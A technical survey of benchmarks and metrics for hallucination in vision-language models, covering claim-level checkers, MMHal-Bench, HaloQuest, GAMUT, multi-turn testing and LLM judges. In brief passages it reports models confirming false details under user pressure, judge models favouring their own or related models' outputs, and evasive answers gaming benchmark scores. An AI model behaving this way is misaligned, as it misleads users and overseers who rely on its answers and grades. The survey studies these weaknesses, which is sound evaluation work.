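| CLIPScore | 0.025 | 0.001 |

VisExMEM is the best open metric here, but on single claims it leads VQAScore by only 0.029. VQAScore uses the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether a picture shows what a text describes. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model from OpenAI, is far ahead of both without any special training. It also wrote the claims for AGITA-Bench, which may have helped it, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

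Some of the remaining disagreement between metrics and people must come from the human ratings, because people also disagree with each other. Seven annotators rated the same 30 images, and their average agreement on single claims was a weighted kappa of 0.564, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only one person rated each of the other 570 images.

The case for VisExMEM is mainly practical. It takes 8.9 seconds per image, against about 30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and anyone who keeps a copy can repeat a test exactly. Running GPT-5.6 Sol claim by claim on AGITA-Bench and eight other benchmarks cost about $650. That seems worth the money for a one-off comparison of a few models, but VisExMEM is the more realistic choice for scoring every small change to a method.

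### Relation errors in 2026

Automatic methods can now check free text for wrong attributes and relations, as well as for objects that are not in the image. But many papers on relation hallucination use questions with fixed answers.

| Error | Checked in free text by | Checked with fixed-answer questions by |
|---|---|---|
| Absent object | CHAIR, AMBER, OVFact, FaithScore, VisExMEM | POPE, AMBER |
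| Wrong attribute, count or action | FaithScore, VisExMEM | AMBER |
| Wrong relation | FaithScore, VisExMEM | MMRel, R-Bench, Reefknot, AMBER (contact only) |

OVFact also catches some wrong attributes, when the adjective affects its detector's output. Answer hallucination doesn't fit in the table, because an answer can be wrong for the question even when every claim in it is true of the picture.

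Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement*, show how much harder relations can be than objects. For each of 1,500 R-Bench images, they asked four models one question about an object and one about an action. Accuracy was above 90% on the objects and about 15 points lower on the actions. Both questions were about the same image, so differences in image difficulty can't explain the gap.

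Their method strengthens a model's attention to the parts of a picture where an action takes place. It raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on MMRel's questions about actions in real photographs from 71.1% to 78.1%. When GPT-5-mini rated open-ended answers from 0 to 10, the score rose only from 7.84 to 7.91. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but such a small rise is poor evidence that a large gain on yes/no questions carries over to free text. A claim-level metric would have shown whether the model made fewer relation errors in its written answers.

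Scores on the yes/no tests can also differ widely between papers. Qin and colleagues report an accuracy of 58.4% for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER's relation questions, where Wang and colleagues had reported 73.9%. The new method raised accuracy to 71.8%, still below the 73.9% originally reported without it. Different prompts or a changed set of questions might explain the gap. The comparison within the newer paper can still be fair, but its figures can't safely be compared with those in AMBER's original table.

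A model can also score passably on these tests without relying much on the image. *When Relations Break* (2026) tested five models on R-Bench with the images upright and turned on their sides. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.1% after a 90-degree turn. DeepSeek-Janus scored exactly 64.66% in all three positions. The simplest explanation is that it gave the same answer to every question, as some of the first models did on POPE. The paper also uses multiple-choice questions from Reefknot, which make this easier to detect.

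### Weighting errors by severity

A wrong shade of brown and an invented child in the road each count as one false claim. Some work from 2026 grades errors by severity, but it uses the word in two different senses.

Severity can mean how firmly a model commits to something unsupported. *Tone Matters* (2026) studies how the wording of a prompt affects hallucination. It has GPT-4o-mini grade each response from 1 to 5, with higher grades for more confident and specific fabrications. A follow-up, *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), gives the judge the prompt and the response but not the image. Grades of 3 or higher count as hallucinations, and a grade of 3 covers tentative or indirect claims.

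The judge can grade answers without seeing the image because the prompt always asks about something that is missing from it, so any positive answer is wrong. Withholding the image also keeps the judge from adding visual mistakes of its own. The same method couldn't grade an ordinary caption, in which some claims are true. The firmness of an answer is also a poor measure of its consequences, since a model can be very confident about a harmless detail.

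In the second meaning, severity is how much an error matters. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) uses existing annotations that grade errors as minor (1), moderate (2) or major (3), and averages the grades for each response. This means that additional minor errors can lower a response's severity. A response with one major error has a severity of 3, while a response with the same error and three minor ones has a severity of 1.5. Adding up the grades would avoid this, though it would penalise long responses.

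They use these grades only to train LLaVA-1.5 and evaluate it with unweighted metrics. Each training pair has a better and a worse response, and the model learns to favor the better one by a wider margin if the worse one has severe errors. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 35.9% to 25.5% with severity-weighted training and to 25.2% with standard training on similar pairs, while Cover fell by about two points in both cases. The weighting may have removed more of the serious errors, but AMBER can't show this because it counts all invented objects equally. It also can't show whether the training reduced attribute and relation errors in free text, though the training annotations include both.

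FaithScore's formula gives each claim a weight, but as Jing and colleagues print it, a heavier weight on a false claim doesn't lower the score. A false claim has an s_i of 0, so its weight drops out of the numerator, and the denominator counts claims rather than weights. Dividing by the sum of the weights would fix this. If the cat and the lamp each had a weight of 3 and every other claim a weight of 1, the output about the boy would still score 7/13 (54%) under the printed formula, but 7/17 (41%) under the corrected one. Someone would still have to decide whether an invented cat is three times as bad as a guitar of the wrong colour, and that probably depends on whether the output is for a photo album or a guide for a blind pedestrian.

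## MMHal-Bench and HaloQuest: grading answers to open questions

Ji and colleagues reproduce another of Flamingo's answers. When asked what was on a phone's screen, the model replied "A text message from a friend", although the picture doesn't show what is on the screen.

Counting absent objects can't show whether this reply is right. Phones display messages, so the reply may not name anything absent, and a list of the objects in the picture wouldn't include the contents of a screen nobody can see. Some wrong answers name no object at all, such as "grey" in reply to a question about the color of a cat that isn't there. The right reply can also be that the image doesn't show the answer, which earns no credit under an object metric.

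Checking atomic claims, as FaithScore does, gets closer because a verifier could reject the claim about the message. But a reply that ignored the question and accurately described the phone's case would still get full marks. MMHal-Bench and HaloQuest instead give a judge model the question, the reply and a reference answer, and the judge grades the reply as a whole.

### MMHal-Bench: a scale from 0 to 6

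*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced MMHal-Bench alongside LLaVA-RLHF, a model trained on human preferences between answers. The benchmark has 96 questions about photographs from Open Images, covering twelve kinds of object and eight types of question: attributes, comparisons, counts, positions, surroundings, descriptions of the whole image, absent objects, and a mixed group that includes reading text. Sun and colleagues chose questions that made the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinate, so that model's score is low by design.

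The judge is GPT-4, which at the time accepted only text through its public interface. It therefore gets the names of the object classes in the photograph and a human-written answer in place of the image. It writes a short explanation and then picks a rating:

| Informativeness | Without hallucination | With hallucination |
|---|---:|---:|
| Very informative, with good analysis or reasoning | 6 | – |
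| Very informative | 5 | 2 |
| Somewhat informative | 4 | 1 |
| Not informative | 3 | 0 |

Papers usually report the average rating and the hallucination rate, which is the share of replies rated below 3.

The judge's instructions include graded examples. In one, a sign in the photograph welcomes people to Houston, Texas. The model's answer is that the picture shows an airport, but that it is impossible to tell which one from the image. This answer counts as free of hallucination, because a model may express uncertainty or fail to answer as long as it makes no false claim about the picture. The grade is generous, since the sign at least names the city.

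In 94% of cases, GPT-4 agreed with people on whether a reply contained a hallucination. The replies came from LLaVA and IDEFICS, which GPT-4 judged to have hallucinated on 84% and 61% of the questions. A judge that always answered "hallucination" would therefore have agreed with people roughly 72% of the time. GPT-4 is clearly better than that, but the 94% covers only the yes/no decision, not the ratings for informativeness.

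### HaloQuest: questions that the image cannot answer

Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024), in *HaloQuest*, built a larger set, with 7,140 questions for training and 608 for testing. The test questions come in three types:

- 304 have a false premise, such as asking about a lion in a picture of giraffes;
- 121 have insufficient context, such as asking for the name of a building that the picture doesn't identify;
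- 183 are visually challenging, such as asking about the exact position of a cat's paws.

About a third of HaloQuest's test questions use photographs from Open Images, and the rest use AI-generated pictures from online galleries. Annotators chose images that were unusual but still understandable. For each image, crowd workers wrote one question that nobody could answer by looking at it and one about a subtle detail. Language models wrote further questions from statements about the image that people had marked true or false. Wang and colleagues then had existing models try the questions and dropped or rewrote those that people judged too easy.

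The automatic grader, Auto-Eval, is a version of Gemini that reads the question, the reply and the reference answers. It fills in a form with the main point of the reply and the main point of the reference, then decides whether the two agree. Writing out the main point helps with short replies. If the question is whether the bee is sitting on the flower's petals and there is no bee in the image, the grader expands "yes" into the claim that a bee is sitting there, which makes the conflict with the reference obvious.

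Auto-Eval agreed with people on 95.3% of replies, compared with 93.4% for a plain prompt without a form. Most of the replies were wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would have agreed at least 74% of the time. Across models, Auto-Eval's accuracy scores correlated at 0.99 with human scores, while BLEU, CIDEr, ROUGE and METEOR did not correlate well. But the models' accuracy ranged from 7% to 76%, so a grader could rank them correctly despite sizeable errors in each score. On questions with insufficient context, people accepted 80.6% of GPT-4o's replies and Auto-Eval accepted 68.7%. For the larger MiniGPT-4, people accepted 36.4% and Auto-Eval accepted 51.2%.

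The table shows some of the human-graded results. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only the questions about images without people.

| Model | False premise | Insufficient context | Visually challenging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA, 13 billion parameters | 2.3% | 2.5% | 30.6% |
| InstructBLIP, 12 billion parameters | 28.4% | 6.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 68.5% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.4% | 91.0% | 57.3% |

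LLaVA almost never challenged a question, though it could answer nearly a third of the hard questions about visible details. Gemini 1.5 Pro was very good at recognising unanswerable questions but much weaker on details. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference. Both models are old, but PVFH-Bench found in 2026 that newer ones still accept many false premises.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that larger models don't necessarily hallucinate less, because BEiT-3, with only 0.7 billion parameters, got 35.9% right and beat every other open model. But their own results for the three types of question imply that BEiT-3's overall accuracy was about 25%, which would put it level with InstructBLIP. The conclusion may still be right, but BEiT-3 is weak evidence for it until someone explains the discrepancy.

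### What colour is the cat?

If someone asks a model "What colour is the cat?" about the invented photograph of the boy with his guitar and the dog on the rug, the reference answer is that there is no cat. The two benchmarks would probably grade three possible replies as follows.

| Reply | MMHal-Bench | HaloQuest |
|---|---|---|
| "The cat is grey." | 0 to 2, hallucination | Wrong |
| "There is no cat in the picture." | 4 or 5, no hallucination | Correct |
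| "I can't tell what colour the cat is." | 3, no hallucination | Wrong |

The first two replies are easy to grade. The third is strictly true, but it doesn't correct the premise, so someone who couldn't see the picture would think there was a cat in it. MMHal-Bench's instructions permit uncertainty, so the judge would probably give it a 3, although a strict judge could object to the words "the cat". In HaloQuest, the plain-prompt version of the grader had an explicit rule that a reply is wrong if it says it cannot provide an answer. The form-based version would probably reach the same verdict by comparing main points.

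HaloQuest's verdict on this question seems right. Sun and colleagues are more lenient with a real example, in which a photograph shows a parked motorcycle with no rider and the question asks for the rider's gender. LLaVA-RLHF replied that the image didn't provide enough information and that the rider could be a man or a woman. Sun and colleagues present this as a case of reduced hallucination. The reply improves on that of LLaVA, which called the rider a woman, but it still refers to a rider who isn't there.

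The same kind of refusal, such as "I can't tell," would be the best possible answer if the question asked for the dog's name. Grading therefore depends on why a question has no answer, and both benchmarks rely on the reference answer to supply that reason.

### High scores for saying little

A model that refused every question in MMHal-Bench and scored 3 each time would have a hallucination rate of zero and a higher average than the best model Sun and colleagues tested, which averaged 2.53. They warn that short or evasive replies can score well, and recommend also using a benchmark that measures general helpfulness.

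The average score can also rise without any fall in hallucination. Training on human preferences raised the average of their 7-billion-parameter model from 1.76 to 2.05, while its hallucination rate went from 67% to 68%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 2.43 to 2.53 and the rate from 55% to 57%. The training seems to have made the replies more informative but not more accurate.

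HaloQuest has a similar weakness, because 425 of its 608 test questions have a false premise or insufficient context. A model that answered every question with "The image doesn't show that" could get about 70% right if the grader accepted that answer for both types.

Wu and colleagues provide a real example of this. They tested their retrying version of LLaVA-1.5, which becomes more cautious as the threshold falls.

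| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | MMHal-Bench average | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | HaloQuest, all | False premise | Insufficient context | Visually challenging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unmodified | 2.11 | 54% | 22.6% | 17.1% | 10.7% | 39.5% |
| Threshold 0.003 | 2.56 | 47% | 30.7% | 31.8% | 26.9% | 31.5% |
| Threshold 0.0003 | 3.28 | 30% | 32.3% | 29.4% | 58.8% | 18.7% |

The most cautious version has the best overall score on both benchmarks, but it correctly answers fewer than half as many visually challenging questions as the unmodified model. It also named only about half as many objects on AMBER. It might suit someone who mostly asks questions that can't be answered from the picture, but it would be a poor assistant for reading details.

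Part of the gain also comes from a special prompt. The modified model often returned an empty reply to questions it couldn't answer. Wu and colleagues then asked again, telling it to point out the false premises or missing information instead of answering directly. That instruction reveals much of what the benchmark is meant to test.

Models can be made more cautious without this much loss. Wang and colleagues trained four models on HaloQuest's training questions together with ordinary ones. The models' human-graded accuracy was 16 to 23 points higher than after training on the ordinary questions alone. BLIP2's accuracy on visually challenging questions rose from 26.8% before this training to 38.3% after it, so it had not merely learned to reject every question.

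### Separating omissions from errors

One remedy is to record an answer's omissions and errors separately. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* with GAMUT, a Meta AI benchmark of 1,813 questions about real photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. A typical question asks what a dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it.

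Each question comes with a list of about 15 checks. A language model drafted these from web sources, and people then verified and revised them. Some checks cover a single fact, and others cover the order of steps or ask for at least two examples from a longer list. For each check, the judge decides whether the answer meets it (M), partly meets it (P), misses it (S) or contradicts it (C). The score for a group of checks is then:

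s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

Suppose a group has ten checks. An answer that meets six and omits four scores 0.60. An answer that meets six, omits two and contradicts two scores (6 − 4) / (6 + 2 + 4), or 0.17. Omitting a fact therefore lowers the score, but contradicting it lowers the score much more. The overall score weights essential facts at 0.6, useful ones at 0.3 and background at 0.1.

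Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 58.7%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53.1%. But Claude's answers contradicted 2.6% of the checks and missed 38.6%, while Gemini's contradicted 4.1% and missed 29.2%. A user who cares most about avoiding errors could reasonably use the published verdicts to choose Claude despite its lower overall score.

GAMUT mostly measures factuality, in the terms of the survey that separates faithfulness from factuality, and is not a hallucination metric in the sense that MMHal-Bench is. Most of its checks concern facts from the web rather than the contents of the photograph, and an invented detail that no check mentions does not lower the score. When Chen and colleagues removed the photographs and named the subject in the question instead, every model's score rose by between 7 and 22 points, but the best score was still only 73.7%, a shortfall that has nothing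 to do with reading images.

*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines checks more harshly, though it grades long descriptions rather than answers to questions. Each image has about four essential facts and six details that models often get wrong. A description that fails on any essential fact scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the share of the details it gets right. If a model got each of four essential facts right 90% of the time, independently, it would score 0 on 34% of the images. The same rule would suit questions where one mistake ruins the answer, such as reading a dose from a label. But a description also scores 0 if it leaves out an essential fact, so a low score doesn't show that a model hallucinates.

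### Small samples and changing judges

With only 96 questions, MMHal-Bench can't detect small differences. For a hallucination rate of 57%, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 96) = 0.099

MMHal-Bench's margin of error is about 10 points either way. The fall from 54% to 47% in the results from Wu and colleagues could easily be chance, but the fall to 30% is too large for that. Results for a single type of question are nearly useless, because twelve questions give a margin of about 28 points when the true rate is 50%. HaloQuest's margin is much smaller, at about 4 points for an accuracy of 30%, although it rises to about 8 points for the 121 questions with insufficient context.

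Changing the judge can also change the scores. Wu and colleagues graded MMHal-Bench with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so anyone using GPT-4o today would have to regrade the old replies before comparing results. For HaloQuest, Wu and colleagues used a newer Gemini judge than the original paper did, but their table lists GPT-4o at 63.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 77.9%, the same figures as in the original paper. Those two rows therefore appear to come from the old judge and from images without people, and readers can't safely compare them with the rest of the table.

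GAMUT shows directly how much scores can depend on the judge. Chen and colleagues graded the same answers from 14 models with three judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the models in the same order, with scores within 2 points of each other. Qwen3-VL 235B, a weaker judge, gave scores 4 to 11 points higher than Gemini's.

| Model that answered | Judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judged by Qwen3-VL 235B | Difference |
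|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 38.8% | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0% | 44.0% | 11.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.3% | 22.1% | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 9.3 |

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that no judge favours its own answers holds for Gemini and Claude, but the Qwen judge gave its largest increase to itself and its second largest to the smaller Qwen model, which moved both up the ranking. This could be favouritism, or it could be because the Qwen models contradicted the checks more often than any others, so a judge that overlooks contradictions would help them most. Either way, a judge from the same family as a model being tested is a bad choice, as it was when LLaVA-1.5 checked its own claims for FaithScore.

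### Questions that depend on the last answer

People often ask a model several questions about a picture, and an early mistake can affect the later answers. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with CEDI, a system in which GPT-4o plays the user. GPT-4o gets a scene graph of the image and invents a situation and a goal, such as a visually impaired person looking for the restroom in a restaurant. It then questions the model, choosing each question based on the previous replies. Some questions are ordinary or ask for clarification, while others ask about plausible but absent things or rest on a false premise.

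In one exchange, much like the invented one about the cat, GPT-4o's question was what colour the cat on a desk was, when there was no cat, and LLaVA-1.5 answered that it was black. In another, a sign gave the no-parking hours as 8 am to 2 pm. GPT-4o's prompt suggested 7 am to 7 pm and requested a double-check, and Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly confirmed those hours. A benchmark with one question per image would miss this kind of error, because it comes from giving in to pressure from the user.

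People marked the hallucinations in the resulting conversations. For LLaVA-1.5, 38.3% of sentences contained one, compared with 18.3% in its captions. For InternVL3-8B, the figures were 26.6% and 15.0%. The examiner's choice of questions seems to matter more than the number of turns. In a simpler version, where the examiner only imitated sample conversations, the rates for the two models were 16.6% and 6.4%, both lower than for captions.

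When models could see the earlier conversation, a larger share of the objects they mentioned were missing from the record. This share rose from about 26% to between 30% and 32% within the first third of the conversation, then levelled off. When models answered each question without seeing the earlier ones, it was about 21% to 25% after the first few turns. Models tended to repeat and elaborate on what they had already said. Some of the missing objects may be real ones that the annotators overlooked, but that would affect both conditions.

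Grading a conversation is harder than grading one answer. Li and colleagues compared several graders' scores with the number of hallucinations people had marked, using 50 images for each of four models. The correlations were between −0.02 and 0.33 for MMHal-Bench's judge, and between 0.22 and 0.33 for their own grader, which turns the conversation into a scene graph and compares it with the recorded one. Their grader was more consistent, but it is still a poor guide to any one conversation. With 50 images, a correlation of 0.3 has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 either way, so the data can't establish which grader is better. The comparison is also a little unfair to MMHal-Bench's judge, which was designed to rate a reply as a whole, not to count errors.

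CEDI also gives reason to doubt improvements measured on single answers. Li and colleagues tested four methods for reducing hallucination, including the one from Wu and colleagues, and compared the modified models with the originals. Only RLAIF-V, which trains a model on feedback from other AI models, reduced hallucination consistently. The other three did about as well as the original models or worse.

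## DetailVerifyBench: testing the checkers on long captions

FaithScore and several later metrics use a model to check each claim, so the checker's mistakes affect the score. Suppose a caption contains 100 claims, 5 of them false, and the checker flags 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. On average, it flags 4 false claims and 4.75 true ones. The reported error rate is therefore 8.75% instead of 5%, and more than half of the flags are on true claims.

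The formula is the one for OVFact's precision, with errors counted instead of accepted objects. If h is the share of claims that are false, c the share of those that the checker catches, and a the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, the average reported rate r is:

r = c × h + a × (1 − h)

For the checker in the example, this gives:

| True error rate | Reported error rate |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 5.75% |
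| 5% | 8.75% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% |

This checker overstates low error rates and understates high ones. If a model's true error rate falls by four-fifths, from 5% to 1%, the reported rate falls by only about a third.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend undoing the bias with a formula from 1978:

h = (r − a) / (c − a)

Here that gives (0.0875 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 5%. But people have to check a sample of claims by hand to measure c and a, and for rare errors the sample has to be large. If the estimate of a came from only 100 true claims, the uncertainty in a alone would give the corrected rate a margin of error of about ±5 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. With 2,000, the margin would be about ±1.2 points.

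### Marking errors word by word

To test a checker, people mark the errors in real outputs, and a program compares the checker's marks with theirs. Developers adopted automatic checkers partly to avoid paying for human annotation, but Chen and colleagues note in their survey that developing and testing these checkers still requires human-labelled benchmarks.

In *DetailVerifyBench* (April 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the checkers on long captions. They collected 1,000 images and had Gemini 3 Pro, a commercial model from Google, describe each in detail. The captions average about 200 words, compared with about 14 in HAT, the test set built for ALOHa. They asked the model for facts that someone could verify in the image, not the image's mood or what might happen next.

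The annotators corrected each caption, keeping as much of the original wording as they could. A program then compared the two versions and marked the changed words. The counts of wrong words below come from Wang and colleagues' project page.

| 200 images of each kind | Average words per caption | Captions with an error | Places with an error | Wrong words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Screenshots | 196 | 68% | 274 | 425 |
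| Nature | 148 | 26% | 69 | 173 |
| Charts | 197 | 41% | 192 | 322 |
| Film frames | 214 | 88% | 613 | 1,094 |
| Posters | 257 | 90% | 576 | 1,235 |

About 1.6% of all the words are wrong. Misread text is the most common error in screenshots and charts, and wrong spatial relations are the most common in film frames and posters.

Annotators cross-checked the captions, and any batch that fell below a 97% acceptance threshold went back for revision. This threshold doesn't show how often two people marking the same caption independently would choose the same words, and Wang and colleagues report no such figure. They also paid annotators 17 yuan for a caption with errors and 12 for one without, which encourages careful searching but may also encourage doubtful corrections.

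Exact word boundaries also affect the score. In the invented output from earlier, "A boy on a couch plays a red guitar. A dog sleeps beside him, near a cat and a lamp," an annotator might change "red" to "brown", replace "beside him", and delete "near a cat and a lamp". That marks nine words as wrong. If a checker flags "red guitar", "cat" and "lamp", it has found three of the four mistakes, but its recall is 3/9 because it missed "beside him" and the small words around "cat" and "lamp". Its precision is 3/4 because "guitar" was not a mistake.

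### Inserting errors on purpose

Hand-marking is expensive, so Wang and colleagues also made a version with artificial errors. Gemini 3 Flash changed details in the corrected captions, such as a number, a colour or the camera angle. GPT-5.2 then tried to find the changes without seeing the images. Their program removed any changes GPT-5.2 found, because a checker could catch them from the text alone, and Gemini 3 Flash tried again with this feedback.

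Two rounds of filtering made the errors harder to find. When GPT-5.2 checked the captions with the images, its recall was 53%, down from 75% before any filtering. Recall for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which had no part in the filtering, fell by about as much, from 71% to 47%. This suggests that GPT-5.2's recall didn't fall mainly because it had also been the filter.

### What the checkers missed

Wang and colleagues tested 14 models by asking each to copy the caption and put tags around the wrong words. The table shows seven of the models.

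| Checker | Precision, real errors | Recall, real errors | Precision, inserted errors | Recall, inserted errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 15% | 16% | 62% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 12% | 76% | 66% |
| Seed2.0-pro | 13% | 12% | 59% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13% | 10% | 70% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 9% | 43% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 7% | 22% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 8% | 46% | 53% |

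Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, had the highest F1 on real errors, at 13%. Going by these figures, it missed 84% of the wrong words, and 85% of the words it flagged as wrong were correct.

The overall figures for real errors may be too low. Seed2.0-pro's overall recall is 12%, but its recall is higher than that for every type of error except shape. This could happen if the overall figures are averages over captions, with each caption that has no errors scored as 0. About 37% of the captions have none, so even a perfect checker would score only about 63%. If so, recall on the captions that do contain errors would be about 1.6 times the printed figure, or roughly 26% for Qwen3.5-397B, which is still low.

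False alarms are rarer than the precision figures might suggest. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's reported precision and recall applied to all the captions pooled, it would have caught about 390 wrong words and flagged about 2,050 correct ones, or only about 1% of the correct words. Most of its flags are wrong because the captions contain about 60 correct words for every wrong one.

Wang and colleagues break recall down by type of error, but they can't do the same for precision because a flag on correct text has no error type.

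| Error | Qwen3.5-397B, real | Gemini 3.1 Pro, real | GPT-5.4, real | Qwen3.5-397B, inserted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misread text | 38% | 37% | 26% | 89% |
| Material | 37% | 22% | 9% | 67% |
| Number | 26% | 17% | 13% | 65% |
| Colour | 22% | 11% | 7% | 79% |
| Object category | 22% | 17% | 11% | 65% |
| Shape | 21% | 21% | 11% | 57% |
| Spatial relation | 14% | 13% | 12% | 69% |
| Other | 21% | 15% | 12% | 69% |

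Qwen3.5-397B's recall was 69% on inserted scene errors and 22% on inserted camera-detail errors. The real captions had too few errors of either type to test.

Errors in spatial relations are the most common real errors and the ones that Qwen3.5-397B missed most often. Checkers also tend to miss it when a caption mentions an absent object that would usually belong in the scene. The caption for one screenshot listed a Safari icon in a Mac's dock, where one normally appears, and most of the checkers didn't notice that it was missing from the image.

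Inserted errors are much easier to find than real ones, but the checkers rank in nearly the same order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for F1. Inserted errors are therefore a reasonable shortcut for comparing checkers, but a poor way to estimate how many real errors a checker will catch. Individual models can be exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both had an F1 of 7% on real errors, but on inserted errors Claude scored 9% and GPT-5.4 scored 45%. Claude's recall was 10% or lower on every type of inserted error, so the cause may be the output format rather than its ability to see the errors.

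### Some captions are harder to check

Gemini 3 Pro wrote every caption in DetailVerifyBench, and results from another benchmark suggest that this model's errors are unusually hard to find. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people label about 104,000 sentences as correct or incorrect, most of them from captions by ten models. Each checker saw only the image and one sentence, then scored that sentence from 0 to 100. The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%.

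GPT-5 reached 85.4% when checking captions by ShareCaptioner, an open model from 2023, but none of the 21 checkers exceeded 62.2% on Gemini 3 Pro's captions. Saito and colleagues attribute the gap to strong models making fewer and subtler mistakes. DetailVerifyBench is therefore a poor guide to how well a checker works on an older model such as LLaVA-1.5. *ZINA*, a 2026 paper on finding and correcting errors, has a broader set of word-level marks. Its 211 annotators marked the wrong passages in about 6,900 outputs from twelve models.

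Saito and colleagues also found that checkers are weak on numbers and on which way things face. The checkers struggled to mark the exact error even when told that the sentence contained one. Only 24.2% of the passages marked by the best of four checkers overlapped enough with people's marks to count as correct.

### Checkers and their own family

A model may overlook an error for the same reason it made it. The HalDec-Bench results for two strong checkers suggest that this happens:

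| Checker | GPT-4o's captions | GPT-5's captions | Gemini 3 Pro's captions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.7% | 75.8% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 69.8% | 60.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro outperforms GPT-5 at checking captions written by GPT-4o and GPT-5, but does worse than GPT-5 on its own captions. Both checkers faced the same captions, so the difficulty of Gemini 3 Pro's captions can't explain the reversal. GPT-5 shows no such weakness here. It trails Gemini 3 Pro by about as much on its own captions as on GPT-4o's.

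Llama 4 shows a smaller effect. The 109-billion-parameter version nearly matched Qwen3-235B on ShareCaptioner's captions (80.8% against 81.9%) but fell behind on its own captions (59.9% against 65.2%). A larger Llama 4 scored 64.7% on the smaller one's captions, about the same as Qwen3-235B, so this comparison offers little evidence that Llama 4 models share a weakness.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) looked for favouritism more directly in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs, then scored the captions from all twelve. To separate favouritism from quality, Koyama and colleagues adjusted for how generous each judge was and how well each model's captions scored overall. After these adjustments, every model scored its own captions higher than the twelve judges did on average. For example, one Gemini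 2.5 Pro caption mistook some wood for beehives and invented a beekeeper. Gemini gave it full marks, while most of the other judges scored it below their own averages.

Judges also favoured captions from related models. Four models built on Qwen rated one another higher than expected in nine of twelve cases, and LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors. The study measured general caption quality, so it doesn't show how much favouritism changes a hallucination rate. To reduce the bias, Koyama and colleagues combined the scores of five judges. The combined scores showed almost no average preference for the five models' own captions, and they agreed with people's ratings slightly better than GPT-4o's did on one dataset and slightly worse on another.

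Choosing a judge from another company helps only if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. These were text questions, so the figure may differ for images, but it is a good reason not to assume that two strong models make different mistakes.

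### New versions of the same checker

A new version of a checker can change the reported hallucination rate even if the model under test stays the same. On DetailVerifyBench's inserted errors, GPT-5.4 had higher recall than GPT-5.2 but slightly lower precision, which implies that it would flag roughly 23% more words in the same captions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same recall as Gemini 3 Pro and better precision, so it would flag about 8% fewer. Someone who upgraded the checker halfway through a project could mistake either difference for a change in the model under test.

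### When a biased checker still ranks models correctly

A common reply is that researchers often need only to know which model is better. In the example at the start, a second model with 10 false claims in 100 would have a reported rate of 12.5%, against 8.75% for the first. As with OVFact's tools, the reported rates rank the models correctly, apart from random variation, as long as c and a are the same for both models and c is larger than a.

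The order can reverse if c and a differ between the models. Suppose the checker is related to the second model, so it catches only 40% of that model's false claims and flags 2% of its true ones. It then reports 4 + 1.8 = 5.8 errors, and the worse model appears better.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that language models judging answers to biology questions ranked two models in the wrong order. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind and another 11.5. Both judges were much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the answers were Qwen's. The second judge was a Gemma model, so a judge doesn't always favour its own family. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 3 even further behind, by up to 33 points. When Fiedler used a separate human-labelled sample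 for each model and a different correction method, the order was right but Gemma 3's lead was too large.

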